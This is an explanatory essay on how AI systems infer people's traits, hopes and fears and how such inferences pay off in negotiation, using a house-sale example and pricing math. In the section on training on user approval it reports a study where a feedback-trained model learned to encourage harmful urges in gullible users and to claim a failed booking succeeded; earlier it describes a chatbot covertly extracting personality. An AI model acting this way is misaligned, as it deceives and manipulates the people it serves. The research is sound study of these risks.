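# How well AI can read a person's beliefs, traits, hopes and fears, and use them in negotiation and persuasion

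## What it means to target a person's hopes and fears

Psychological targeting means fitting a message or an offer to what the sender believes about the recipient's mind. Salespeople and swindlers did this by intuition long before computers. In the 2010s, researchers and advertisers began using statistical programs to predict personality from traces such as Facebook likes, and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook data, made the practice widely known. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large bodies of text, can both interpret and produce writing, so one system can read someone's messages, infer what the person is like and write the reply. How well it reads people is a separate question from how much the reading helps someone who wants to strike a bargain or change a mind.

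### A seller with a deadline

A woman lists her house at $420,000 and tells every buyer that she won't go lower. She starts a job in another city on 1 September and cannot comfortably pay for two homes. She would also like the house to go to a family.

A home seller's refusal to go below $420,000 is a position. Her interests are the reasons behind it, such as getting enough money for the next house and closing the sale before she leaves. The distinction comes from *Getting to Yes*, the negotiation manual by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton. *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010) summarises positions as what people want and interests as why they want it. The manual advises negotiators to ask the other side "Why?" to understand the "needs, hopes, fears, or desires" that a position serves. Looking for the other side's hopes and fears is thus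 standard advice, and Fisher, Ury and Patton mean it kindly. For example, a buyer who learns when the seller is leaving can offer to close early.

Her reservation value is the worst deal she would accept rather than walk away. Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation* (BATNA stands for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), gives the rule that an acceptable deal must be worth at least the expected value of whatever would follow a refusal. Suppose she sees an even chance of another buyer at $410,000 before she leaves, and expects that otherwise the house will stand empty for a while and bring her $380,000 after the extra costs. The expected value of refusing is then $395,000, so she should refuse anything less. If the chance of another buyer drops to one in five by mid-August, that value drops to $386,000. A buyer who knows when she is leaving can therefore gain by stalling. More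 generally, Sebenius writes that when delay hurts only the other side, a negotiator's best alternative to agreeing now may be to keep negotiating without agreeing.

The property trade already treats knowledge of a client's motivations as worth money. California law, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, counts a client's "motivations" as confidential information, along with a seller's willingness to take less than the listing price, and restricts what an agent who acts for both sides may tell one about the other. The State of Maine warns its estate agents with a story about sellers who talk freely to an agent about their motivation and price, then list with someone else. The first agent would have to share everything they told him with his own buyers.

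Hope, on the standard philosophical account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hope, is a desire for an outcome together with a belief that the outcome is possible. Fear is similar, with aversion in place of desire. The seller hopes that children will grow up in her house, and she fears leaving it unsold. Someone who knows this can appeal to what she wants or change how likely she thinks it is. A buyer can offer her an outcome she wants by promising to close on 25 August. He can also change her estimate of the odds. If he convinces her in July that the chance of another buyer is one in five when it is really one in two, her reservation value falls by $9,000.

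A trait, by contrast, is a lasting tendency, such as being anxious or sociable. The seller may be calm about nearly everything and still lie awake worrying about 1 September.

### Informing, persuading, manipulating, threatening

Informing the seller means giving her true and relevant facts, such as how long similar houses nearby took to sell. Persuading her means offering reasons she can weigh, for instance that a sale sure to close in July is worth more to her than a higher bid that depends on a bank's approval. Manipulating her means getting her to decide based on a fear, hope or belief that the buyer has distorted, or wearing her down with pressure that gives her no better reason to agree. Threatening her means attaching a penalty to refusal, as when a buyer under contract announces on 30 August that he will walk away unless she cuts the price.

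Threats are the easiest way of targeting hopes and fears to recognise. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. The line between persuasion and manipulation is much less settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists, among everyday manipulative tactics, focusing someone's attention on a thing she fears and heightening the fear. It sorts the rival definitions of manipulation into three families, each of which faces counterexamples. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reasoning, often by staying hidden, but nagging and guilt trips are visible. Others treat it as trickery that induces false beliefs or emotions that do not suit the situation, but emotional blackmail need not involve either. A third group treats it as pressure short of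 coercion, which covers emotional blackmail but not trickery.

The trickery account is probably the most useful one for hopes and fears, because it suggests that an outsider can test whether the fear a person acts on is larger than the facts warrant. It also doesn't count honest appeals to fear, such as a graphic warning about smoking, as manipulation, and few people would.

A buyer who holds a profile of the seller (a stored set of statements or scores about her) might tell her only true things, but choose each one because the profile predicts that it will frighten her. Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of, so the buyer manipulates her if she can't easily notice what he is doing. On the trickery account, the answer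 depends on how his selection affects her. Robert Noggle, who defended a version of that account in 1996, would count it as manipulation if she ended up giving a minor risk far more attention than it deserves.

### From data to a changed decision

Targeting her takes four steps. First, the buyer needs data about her, such as messages, posts or her answers to his questions. Second, he or a program he uses has to infer something from the data, for example that she dreads an empty house in September. Third, he has to use that inference to change what he says or offers, perhaps by proposing an early closing date instead of another $5,000. Fourth, this change has to lead her to a different decision than an ordinary offer would have.

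Evidence for any one of these steps is not evidence for the next. A program may infer the seller's fear correctly but write a clumsy letter about it, or write an excellent letter to a seller who would have accepted anyway. Nor does success reliably show that the earlier steps took place, as the "love letters" that American home buyers write to sellers illustrate. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Homebuyer Love Letters May Stir Bias But They Often Work* (2021) describes how Kristine Chadwick wrote to the seller of a house she wanted in Eugene, Oregon, about her husband, three children, two dogs and cat. She got the house, though her bid was not the highest. Chadwick later said the seller had wanted a family who would love the place as she did.

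Chadwick's letter may have matched the seller's hope by chance. Pew reports that Chadwick wrote it because the market was competitive and an agent suggested it, and nothing in the story implies that either of them knew what the seller wanted. A standard letter may therefore have changed the decision without anyone inferring the seller's hopes. Buyers in Northern Virginia also wrote warmly about their family and got their house, but they had made the highest offer, so the letter may have made no difference. For another seller, a house full of children was a reason to say no. A Los Angeles agent told Pew that this seller looked into all his bidders, drove past the rented home of one large family, and was appalled at how they kept it.

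These anecdotes don't show how often such letters work, but Oregon legislators took the effect seriously enough to bar agents from passing the letters on, fearing that sellers would use them to discriminate. A federal judge later threw the law out on free speech grounds, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Federal Judge Tosses Oregon Ban on Real Estate Love Letters* (2022).

Research on AI is divided in the same way. Many studies test only whether a model can infer something about a person. Others test whether a tailored message persuades people, but take the facts about each recipient from a survey rather than having the model infer them.

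### Why most studies measure traits

The inference studies mostly concern the Big Five, which *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) calls the dominant framework in personality psychology. Its traits are openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress). People differ by degree on each trait rather than falling into types. They rate statements about themselves to get their scores, and one common questionnaire has 50 statements, ten for each trait.

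A negotiator would usually rather know about a person's fear over a particular date, such as 1 September, than about their traits. Researchers study traits instead partly because trait scores already exist, sometimes linked to a great deal of the person's writing. Between 2007 and 2012, a Facebook application called MyPersonality let users take a real personality test and donate their profiles to science. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) used its data on 1,000 adults, each with a 100-item questionnaire and 200 status updates. Situational fears are harder to study because each belongs to one transaction and may be gone in a month, so a researcher would have to ask each person at the right moment.

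So a system's accuracy on traits, whether high or low, is only indirect evidence of how well it can find the hopes and fears that matter in a negotiation. A seller who scores high on neuroticism is somewhat more likely to be worried about something, but the buyer can't learn from the score what it is. A situational fear may be easier to discover than a trait, because people often state it ("we have to be out by the end of August") and a model then only has to notice the sentence.

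### What the numbers mean

Trait studies usually report a correlation, r, between the scores that a model infers and the scores that people give themselves. An r of 0 means no relation, and 1 means perfect agreement in how people rank and how far apart they stand. Negative values mean that one score tends to fall as the other rises. Two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reached an average r of .29 from the Facebook posts. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) got .44 from a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to draw out the user's personality in conversation.

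Squaring r gives the share of variance, which is how much of the difference between people the inferred scores account for. That share is about 8% for an r of .29 and about 19% for .44. Both figures seem very low, and they are hard to relate to any decision.

Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, offered a more intuitive translation. If both sets of scores follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the chance that the inferred score puts a person in the correct half of the population is

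P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula can be derived from a plot of inferred scores against self-reported ones, with the averages at the centre. When r is 0, the points form a round cloud, and half of them fall in the two quadrants where both scores are above average or both are below. A positive r stretches the cloud along the diagonal through these quadrants. Rescaling the cloud until it is round again widens each of these quadrants from 90° to 90° plus arcsin(r). The share of people in the two quadrants is that angle divided by 180°.

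An r of .29 gives about 59%, and .44 gives about 65%, where chance is 50%. On these figures, guessing a stranger's personality from a chat is about as reliable as guessing a man's height from his father's. *CL*, an East Carolina University statistics handout by Karl Wuensch, uses an r of .40 for the heights of fathers and sons, which means a man of above-average height has a 63% chance of having a son who is also above average.

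The percentage is an average over everybody, including the many people near the middle, for whom the guess is little better than a coin flip. For someone whose inferred score is two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of people, the same assumptions give a 73% chance of actually being in the upper half when r is .29, and 84% when r is .44. Someone with a list of a million people can send messages only to those with extreme scores, but a buyer negotiating with one seller has to work with whatever score she has.

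A correlation also doesn't measure constant errors, so a model that rated everybody one point too anxious could still have a perfect correlation. In the Facebook study, both models tended to overestimate neuroticism and underestimate conscientiousness and agreeableness.

Self-reports are an imperfect measure of personality. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* lists their familiar faults: people give answers that make them look good, they tire of the questions, and the questionnaire misses how their behaviour varies with the setting. Random error of this kind limits how high r can go, so even a perfect judge of personality would score below 1. Self-flattery can instead raise r. If someone exaggerates his diligence both in his posts and on the questionnaire, a model that rates him as diligent based on those posts will look accurate even though it is wrong.

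The alternatives also have problems. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes an experiment that collected both self-ratings and partner ratings for 155 Czech participants, but partners don't notice everything about each other. Labels from strangers who have only read the text cost less, and *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) criticizes earlier evaluations for relying heavily on such labels or on synthetic data. A model that agrees with strangers' labels reads a text as other readers do, but the model and the readers may all be wrong about the writer.

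Some studies sort people into classes, such as "agreeable" and "not agreeable", and report the percentage that the model gets right. That percentage means little without a chance baseline. If 70% of the people in a data set are labeled "agreeable", a program that labels everyone "agreeable" is right 70% of the time without having learned anything about them. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* found that several earlier studies did not report how their scores or labels were distributed, so readers cannot work out the baseline.

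Testing whether targeting changes decisions requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to different messages and compares the results in percentage points. Suppose that 15% of people give to a charity unprompted, 20% give after a generic message, and 21% give after a message written to fit the reader. The tailored message raises giving by 6 percentage points compared with no message, but personalisation accounts for only 1 of those points. People who receive the generic message are therefore the right control group for measuring what knowledge of the person adds.

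That addition may be small even when both the inference and the writing are sound. Suppose a message has two versions, one for anxious readers and one for calm ones. Each does 4 points better than the generic message with the readers it suits and 4 points worse with the others. A sender who always identified readers correctly would gain 4 points. One who sorts 59% of them correctly gains about 0.7 points, and one who sorts 65% correctly gains about 1.2, because the losses from wrong guesses cancel most of the gains from right ones.

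## How a system builds a model of one person

A sender who has one message for anxious readers and another for calm ones must first tell the two groups apart. Before language models, researchers did this with regression, which fits an equation linking known facts about people to a score. Newer methods need far less preparation, and some can detect a person's worry about one particular deal.

### Regression on Facebook Likes

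The best-known early work used Facebook Likes, which users click to show approval of a page, a band or a product. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers from the MyPersonality application. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 if the person had liked the item and a 0 if not.

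The average person had 170 Likes, so more than 99% of the table was zeros. The researchers used singular-value decomposition, a method from linear algebra, to replace the table's thousands of columns with 100 new ones, called components. Each component is a weighted mix of Likes that tend to go together. Two people who like different heavy metal bands can therefore get similar scores on a component even if they share no Likes.

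A linear regression then turned the components into a prediction:

score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

C₁ to C₁₀₀ are one person's component scores, and the computer chooses α and the βs to bring the predictions as close as possible to the questionnaire results. For attributes with two values, such as Democrat or Republican, the researchers used logistic regression, which produces a probability. They fitted each equation on nine tenths of the people and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this with a different tenth each time until everyone had been in the test group once.

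Predictions from Likes correlated with self-reports at .43 for openness, .40 for extraversion, and .30 or less for the other three traits. When people took the same questionnaire twice, their openness scores correlated at only .50, so Likes were nearly as informative about openness as the test was. This is partly because the test was short, with 20 questions for all five traits.

The study is better known for its percentages, such as 88% for telling gay men from heterosexual men. This figure is the chance that the program, given one man from each group, ranks the pair correctly, not the share of men it would label correctly. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay, and picking them out of the whole sample is much harder than ranking a pair.

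Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page. The predictions relied on likes of popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, that each carried a little information. A system can therefore still infer an attribute when a person withholds the obvious evidence of it.

Two years later, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared this kind of program with people's friends. Among 86,220 volunteers, the program's predictions from Likes had a correlation of .56 with self-reports, compared with .49 for the judgements of Facebook friends. By Dunlap's formula, the program would correctly place someone above or below average on a trait 69% of the time, and a friend would do so 66% of the time. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the program needed 10 Likes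 to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

The comparison favours the program, because the researchers had fitted it to self-reports and the friends had no such training. But the program also predicted outcomes such as substance use and physical health better than the friends did, and the fitting does not explain this as easily. The .56 is high for this kind of research. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues found averages between .29 and .40 for the five traits, according to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*.

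The same method can predict facts that matter more directly in a negotiation. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates. The predictions correlated with actual income at up to r = .43, and the researchers named salary negotiations as one use for such information. An employer who can estimate an applicant's current pay can better guess the lowest offer the applicant would accept.

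A regression can only predict what someone has already measured in many people, so it can't predict most of the fears a person has about a single deal.

### Reading text without training

Zero-shot inference means asking a language model for a judgement without training it on labelled examples of the task. The user supplies the person's text, names the trait and asks for a score. Because a model's answers can vary, researchers often ask several times and average the scores. Peters and colleagues had GPT-4 score every conversation three times.

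These scores agree with self-reports only moderately at best, so the method's main advantage over regression is the range of questions it can answer. A buyer can ask a model how anxious the seller is, but also what she is worried about, and get back a sentence with the evidence for it. He can even use the model as a digital twin, by giving it everything he has on her and asking it to answer as she would. But he doesn't know how often such answers are wrong, because he has nothing to check them against, however plausible they are. The Likes researchers learned their error rate as they fitted the equation, because they had everyone's questionnaire scores.

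A model can also use records other than a person's messages. In *LogToPersona*, a Samsung study, Alajrami, Bohdal and colleagues (2026) gave language models one day of phone activity, including apps opened, searches made and payments completed. The models had to describe the phone's owner under eight headings, from demographics to "motivations and pain points", which covers personal goals, recurring concerns and money troubles.

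A day's log is about 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models take as input), which is too long for a phone to process comfortably. The researchers therefore converted each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and deleted entries whose numbers were very close to those of an entry they had already kept. This removed 61% of the text. Nine models scored between 69 and 77 out of 100 on the full logs, and none lost more than half a point on the shortened ones. However, if a man checks his bank balance nine times in an evening, the shortened log may include only one of those checks, even though the repetition is the best sign that he is worried.

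In this study, a language model invented 1,600 people, wrote a day for each, and then used a description of each person to write their phone log. The other models had to recover that description from the log. Alajrami and colleagues acknowledge that such logs may match their owners more neatly than real ones do. The scoring also gives partial credit for answers with a similar meaning and averages over all eight headings, so the totals don't show how well the models identified people's worries.

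### Asking questions

A chatbot can steer a conversation towards information that a person's posts and logs may not contain. Peters and colleagues, whose chatbot reached an average r of .44, measured how much this steering contributes. They randomly assigned 566 Americans to one of three versions of a GPT-4 chatbot. Each participant sent 15 messages and then filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire.

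The .44 came from the first version, which was told to find out the user's Big Five traits without revealing that it was doing so. The second, told only to get to know the user as one would a new acquaintance, reached .22. The third answered requests like an ordinary assistant and reached .12, which puts people in the correct half about 54% of the time. The same model ran all three chatbots and scored the transcripts, so the differences come from what each chatbot got people to talk about. Results did not differ significantly between participants told to have a natural conversation and those told to use the chatbot however they liked.

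Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was for. They rated the probing chatbot about as natural, pleasant and engaging as the friendly one, and both as more natural and humanlike than the plain assistant. People may therefore not feel interrogated when a chatbot is assessing them, at least in a chat of this length with nothing at stake. A seller who suspects that friendly questions come from a buyer's software has more reason to hold back than a paid volunteer does.

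### Remembering across conversations

Fifteen messages to a plain assistant reveal little about a person, but many people have been sending messages to one for years. Memory features let a chatbot carry information from one conversation into later ones. The version of ChatGPT that researchers have studied most closely could call a tool to save short statements about the user, which were then available to it when it answered later questions. Together, these statements form a profile in plain English, or whatever language the user writes in.

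Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined such profiles in data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had requested their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a detected request from the user. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". The search may have missed some requests, because the example words they give are all English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Even so, the system clearly chose what to keep more often than the user did.

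About 52% of the entries contained psychological information. Dash and colleagues sorted these with GPT-4o, whose labels matched human annotators' labels 93% of the time on a sample. Desires, which include goals and ordinary preferences, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries (roughly 38% of all entries), and emotions in 14% (roughly 7% of all entries). One example in the paper records a user's fear of failure, especially over big career decisions, and another records that a user has felt lonely at times and wants more companionship.

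The researchers also classed 28% of entries as containing personal data under the GDPR, and 7% as containing specially protected kinds, such as health data. More than half of the users with memories had at least one specially protected entry, although OpenAI's documentation said it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless asked. These labels are less reliable than the psychological ones, since GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time. The 28% also looks low, because the GDPR counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data.

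Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory entry also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories. They report this as 84% of memories being grounded in what users said, but a false entry can score well if it reuses the right words. In a more direct check, GPT-4o judged that 77% of entries stated or paraphrased something the user had said, 14% followed from it logically, and 9% had weak support or none. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is probably right, but the same kind of inference could turn a question asked for a friend into a claim about the user.

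The researchers then tried to keep sensitive facts out of the profile by rewriting the user's queries. They adapted smaller, openly available models to predict what ChatGPT would save to memory from a query and to suggest a less personal version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" On about 36 queries from which ChatGPT had saved a memory, GPT-4o rated the new wording less revealing in 94% of cases with one adaptation method and 100% with the other. Human annotators judged the answers to be as useful as before in roughly nine cases out of ten.

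The test was small, and it compared the wording of questions instead of checking what ChatGPT would have stored after reading them. It also treated each question separately. Someone who asks 20 impersonal questions about quitting cannabis has still told the system a lot about themselves, much as Facebook users did without liking any obviously revealing page.

The memory feature has changed since these entries were written, as Dash and colleagues warned it might. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saved memories from "reference memories", which the provider's software infers from past chats. Users can switch both off, but the controls the paper describes let them view and delete only the saved ones. Counting entries, as Dash and colleagues did, would therefore miss part of what a chatbot now uses.

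A home buyer can't use a profile held by a chatbot company without access to it. But the conversations themselves reach more companies than most users probably expect. Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the browser's traffic. Seventeen of the chatbots sent some information to at least one outside company. Most of them sent the conversation's web address or identifier. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable parts of both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what visitors do on a website. The researchers could not observe what the recipients did with the information.

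### Inferring priorities from offers

A buyer who has nothing the seller has written can still learn about her from how she bargains. He can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much one counter-offer should change his beliefs about her.

Suppose a buyer doesn't know that the seller has a job starting on 1 September. He thinks she cares most about either the closing date or the price, and judging by other sellers, he gives the date a 30% chance. He offers $400,000 and proposes to close in October. She has told everyone that she won't go below $420,000, but she comes down to $412,000 and insists on closing by 25 August.

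The buyer has to estimate how likely this reply would be in each case. Suppose that a seller who cares most about the date would answer this way 60% of the time. A seller who cares most about the price would usually hold out for the money and be flexible about the date, so he puts her chance of giving this answer at 15%. Then

P(date matters most | her reply) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.15) = 0.18 / 0.285 ≈ 0.63

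One reply has moved him from 30% to 63%. His odds began at 3 to 7, and the reply is four times as likely from one kind of seller as from the other, so the odds became 12 to 7. If she drops her price again in the next round and keeps the date, another factor of four brings the odds to 48 to 7, or 87%. That is probably too confident, because a seller who is only pretending to care about the date would repeat the pretence, which makes the second reply weaker evidence than the first.

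A program can follow the same procedure with many more possibilities, such as one for each way she might weigh a week's delay against $1,000. It revises all the probabilities after each offer. The result is a counterparty model, which is a negotiator's estimate of what the other side wants, fears and will accept.

The answer is only as reliable as the 60% and the 15%, which this buyer made up. If sellers know that buyers watch for such signals, those who care about price may bluff by insisting on a date, then trade it for money later. If 40% of them insist on a date instead of 15%, the same reply raises the buyer's estimate only from 30% to 39%.

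He may learn more by offering a choice. Suppose he is equally happy to pay $404,000 and close in August or $410,000 and close in October. If nine in ten sellers who care most about the date would prefer the August package, and only two in ten other sellers would, then her picking it raises his estimate of the chance that she cares most about the date from 30% to 66%. Like the chatbot's questions, the choice draws out information she had not planned to give.

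The seller's offers reveal her priorities but not the reasons for them. The date might matter to her because of a job, a divorce or the start of a school year, and her hopes and fears would be different in each case. The buyer would have to learn the reason from what she says or writes.

### Training on users' approval

Each of these methods produces something a person could inspect, such as a score, a sentence or a probability. But a system can also learn to treat people differently according to their weaknesses without anyone building a profile. This can happen through reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more like them. If the reward is a thumbs up from the user, training favours whatever gets a thumbs up from each kind of user.

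Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs or stealing. When every user approved of encouragement, the model learned to give it within a few rounds of training.

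The researchers then changed most of the users so that they rewarded good advice and came across as independent in their background descriptions. A small minority still rewarded encouragement of the harmful behaviour, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the trained model encouraged the harmful behaviour in them and advised nearly everyone else properly. In a demonstration with two almost identical descriptions, changing only the user's character traits changed the advice.

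The model learned to treat gullible people differently without being told to look for them, because training rewarded responses that depended on cues in the text. The effect also appeared when the descriptions of susceptible users did not say that they were gullible, so the model could use other differences between the groups. In effect, it learned to infer susceptibility and act on it in one step, without storing a statement about the user that someone could find or delete.

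The study gives good evidence that a system can infer what a person is like and use it, but only for simulated people whose descriptions differed by design. Real users don't come with a note about their character, and the cues they give may be fainter. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that the result matters as long as some small fraction of real people would reward harmful answers, which seems a safe assumption.

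Averages over all users can hide this kind of targeting. On standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data.

Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but sometimes the chatbot learned a different harmful behavior instead. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Filtering stopped this lie, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

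## What theory says such knowledge is worth in a bargain

Language models that read personality from text correctly judge whether someone is above or below the median on a trait about 60 or 65% of the time. In a simple pricing model, a negotiator who could judge what the other side would pay with the same accuracy would gain little. In other bargains, the same kind of knowledge can leave both sides better off.

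### One offer to one buyer

A man has a concert ticket he can't use, and an hour before the doors open one buyer asks about it. If she doesn't buy it, the ticket is worthless to him. He knows only that she values it at between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. He has time to name one price, which she can accept or refuse.

She accepts a price of p if the ticket is worth at least p to her, which has probability (100 − p)/100. His expected profit is therefore p(100 − p)/100, which is highest at p = 50. At that price he sells half the time and earns $25 on average. If he knew what the ticket was worth to her, he could charge just under that amount, always sell, and earn $50 on average. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) begins with the same case, on a scale from 0 to 1.

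Now suppose he has a program that reads the buyer's messages and labels her "upper half" (the ticket is worth more than $50 to her) or "lower half". The label is right with probability q.

When the label is "upper half", he still charges $50. Every buyer who is actually in the upper half will pay that, and charging more would lose too many of them. Charging less would add only a few buyers the program had mislabeled. He sells whenever the label is right, so he earns 50q on average.

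After a "lower half" label, he should charge less than $50. All the wrongly labelled buyers will accept, and so will a share (50 − p)/50 of the others. His chance of a sale is

(1 − q) + q(50 − p)/50 = 1 − qp/50

and his expected profit is p − qp²/50. This is highest at p = 25/q, where it equals 12.5/q. The two labels are equally common, so his average profit is

½(50q) + ½(12.5/q) = 25q + 6.25/q

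| What he knows about the buyer | Price after "upper half" | Price after "lower half" | Expected profit | Gain over knowing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | $50 | $25.00 | – |
| Her half, 60% accuracy | $50 | $41.67 | $25.42 | $0.42 |
| Her half, 65% accuracy | $50 | $38.46 | $25.87 | $0.87 |
| Her half, 80% accuracy | $50 | $31.25 | $27.81 | $2.81 |
| Her half, 100% accuracy | $50 | $25.00 | $31.25 | $6.25 |
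| Her exact value | her value | her value | $50.00 | $25.00 |

The gain can also be written as 6.25(2q − 1)²/q. Because of the square, predictions only slightly better than a coin flip add almost nothing. Raising accuracy from 50% to 55% adds 11 cents, while raising it from 95% to 100% adds 92 cents.

The same arithmetic applies to a home buyer making one final offer. Suppose the house is worth $420,000 to him, and the lowest price the seller would accept is equally likely to be anywhere from $380,000 to $420,000. Without more information, he should offer $400,000, which she accepts half the time, for an average gain of $10,000. A program that picks the correct half of that range 60% of the time raises his average gain by $167. Being right 80% of the time raises it by $1,125, and knowing her exact minimum raises it by $10,000.

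Rough knowledge doesn't hurt the ticket buyers in this model. The seller changes his price for only one label, and he lowers it, so nobody pays more than $50 and some people who would have gone without a ticket now buy one. When the labels are always right, buyers' average benefit, meaning what the ticket is worth to them minus what they pay, rises from $12.50 to $15.63. But if the seller knows which quarter of the range each buyer is in, his profit rises to $39.06 and their benefit drops to $10.16. If he knows exactly what the ticket is worth to each buyer, he charges that amount and their benefit falls to zero.

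### When a hint is worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this result in 1984. Under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when a decision-maker has none, so the first small amount adds practically nothing. Chade and Schlee point out in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2000) that people who have to pay for information will therefore not buy it in small quantities. Under those conditions, someone buying a single house should either learn a lot about the seller or not try to learn anything.

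The proof's two main assumptions are that a little information changes beliefs only a little, and that a small change in beliefs changes the best action only a little. The ticket seller's case satisfies both, because he can lower his price by a few cents when the label is only slightly better than chance.

De Lara and Gossner (2019) show in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that the value of information depends heavily on the decision-maker's position beforehand. Their example is someone deciding whether to insure a possession. If she is far from buying insurance, slightly bad news about the risk won't change her mind, so it is worth nothing to her. If she is insured and can adjust her cover, the news has a small value, which grows with the square of its size. If she is undecided, even slight news settles the matter, and its value grows in proportion to its size.

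The ticket seller can be in any of these positions, depending on which prices he can charge. Suppose he can charge only $50 or $25. If a label with 65% accuracy places a buyer in the lower half, he still expects more from charging $50 ($17.50) than $25 ($16.88), so he ignores the label. It is worth nothing to him until its accuracy passes two thirds. Suppose instead that buyers pay in $20 notes and he has no change. Without a label, he expects to earn $24 whether he charges $40 or $60. A label with 55% accuracy then adds 40 cents, nearly four times what it adds for a seller who can charge any price.

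Information can also come as a small chance of learning the truth outright, which violates the assumption that beliefs change only a little. In one such example from Chade and Schlee, even the smallest amount of information has value. Suppose the ticket seller's program finds out exactly what the ticket is worth to one buyer in 20 and nothing about the rest. His average profit rises by $1.25, more than he gains from sorting all buyers into halves with 65% accuracy. Personality scores resemble the vague label, since they give a little information about everybody. A message from the home seller saying that she has to be out by the end of August is more like the rare discovery.

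Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the zero result depends on how one measures the amount of information. He shows that even the first small amount has a positive value if the decision-maker always gets the most useful information of a given amount. A buyer who can ask the seller a question is closer to this ideal than one who can only read the seller's old posts.

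### Trading the date for the price

The ticket model's only issue is price, so every extra dollar for one side comes from the other. The house sale also involves a closing date. Suppose the buyer and seller are about to agree on $410,000 with an October closing. Closing in August instead would cost the buyer $6,000 in inconvenience but be worth $16,000 to the seller, who would otherwise pay for two homes. Moving the date would therefore create $10,000 of value for them to share.

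| Deal | Buyer, compared with October at $410,000 | Seller, compared with October at $410,000 |
|---|---|---|
| August, $404,000 | no change | $10,000 better off |
| August, $399,000 | $5,000 better off | $5,000 better off |
| August, $395,000 | $9,000 better off | $1,000 better off |

If neither knows that the other sees the date differently, they may sign the October deal and lose the $10,000. A buyer who has learned that she cares about August can propose an exchange. According to Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, knowing the other side's priorities should help a negotiator in this way, by letting him give up what matters little to him in return for what he values most. The AI agents they tested identified those priorities well but did not reliably profit from them.

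The seller has good reason to tell the buyer that the date matters to her, so that he knows to offer August. She also has good reason not to tell him that August is worth $16,000 to her, because he could then offer $395,000 and keep nearly all the gain. If she knows that August costs him only $6,000, she can hold out for $403,000.

### Deadlines and threats

By mid-August, the home seller's approaching deadline had lowered her reservation value from $395,000 to $386,000. Dread can lower it further. If she would give up $6,000 just to avoid a month of worrying about an empty house, she will accept $380,000. A buyer who knows her reservation value and can make a final offer gains the full amount of each drop, whether he discovered her dread or caused it.

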